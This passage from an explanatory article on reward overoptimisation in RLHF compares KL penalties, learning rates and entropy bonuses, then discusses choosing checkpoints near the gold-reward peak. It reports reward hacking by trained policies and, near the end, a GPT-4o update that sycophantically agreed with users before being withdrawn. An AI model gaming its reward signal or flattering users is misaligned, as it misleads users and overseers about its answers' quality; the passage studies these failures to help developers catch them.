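The unpenalised runs also stopped early, but they scored 4 to 9 points lower than the runs with a KL penalty, so the penalty seems to have done more here than stop training early. The comparison slightly favours the penalties, because the team tuned the strength of each and the unpenalised run had no such setting. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the training preferences, so it is not an independent judge. Even so, the results suggest that the 2022 finding depends on the set-up, as Gao and colleagues had warned it might.

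Çağatan and Akgün measured pace more directly by recording the KL divergence between consecutive policies. With a KL penalty, this divergence stayed bounded throughout, even when they weakened the penalty and the policy eventually overoptimised. Steady, limited change in each round was therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking.

They also found that similar distances from the starting model were harmless in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models but came with severe overoptimisation in the 2.8-billion one. In 2022, by contrast, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

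Another test kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ but reversed the entropy bonus, so that the 1-billion-parameter model was penalised for varied choices. At two of the six weights tested, the model then trained stably at a learning rate that had ruined it with the ordinary bonus. No weight worked at 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used only one random seed, but at the smaller size, changing the objective stabilised training without lowering the learning rate.

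None of these studies plots gold reward against KL divergence for several learning rates or clip ranges, which would test the question directly. They show that two runs can end equally far from the initial policy with answers of different quality, but in each case something other than update size explains the difference at least as well.

### Stopping near the peak

Early stopping needs a checkpoint near the peak and a way to identify that checkpoint. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward is within 5% of its maximum from d = 1.9 to d = 3.6. The fast run is in that range from round 95 to round 181, and the slow run from round 191 to round 362. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 50 rounds would have two near the peak from the fast run and four from the slow run.

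Saving the fast run every 25 rounds would give the same four points on the curve using half as many responses. The slow run's advantage is that it allows more time, which matters if people have to read the answers before the developer decides whether to continue.

The curve is flat near its peak, so finding the exact peak matters little. A policy that stops at half the best distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that goes to twice the best distance gets 61%. The earlier checkpoint is therefore the safer choice for a developer who is unsure where the peak is.

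Recognising the peak is harder, because it can't be seen in the proxy reward, and the KL divergence at the peak varies with the reward model, its data and apparently the policy. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained two reward models, one for training the policy and one for checking it. The check takes little extra work, but both models learn from the same labellers. If the labellers tend to prefer padded answers, both models will probably overrate padding.

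Even several independent checks can miss the problem. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 that agreed with almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Its training used a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. A lower learning rate would have given OpenAI more checkpoints to choose from, but no test to show which had become too agreeable.
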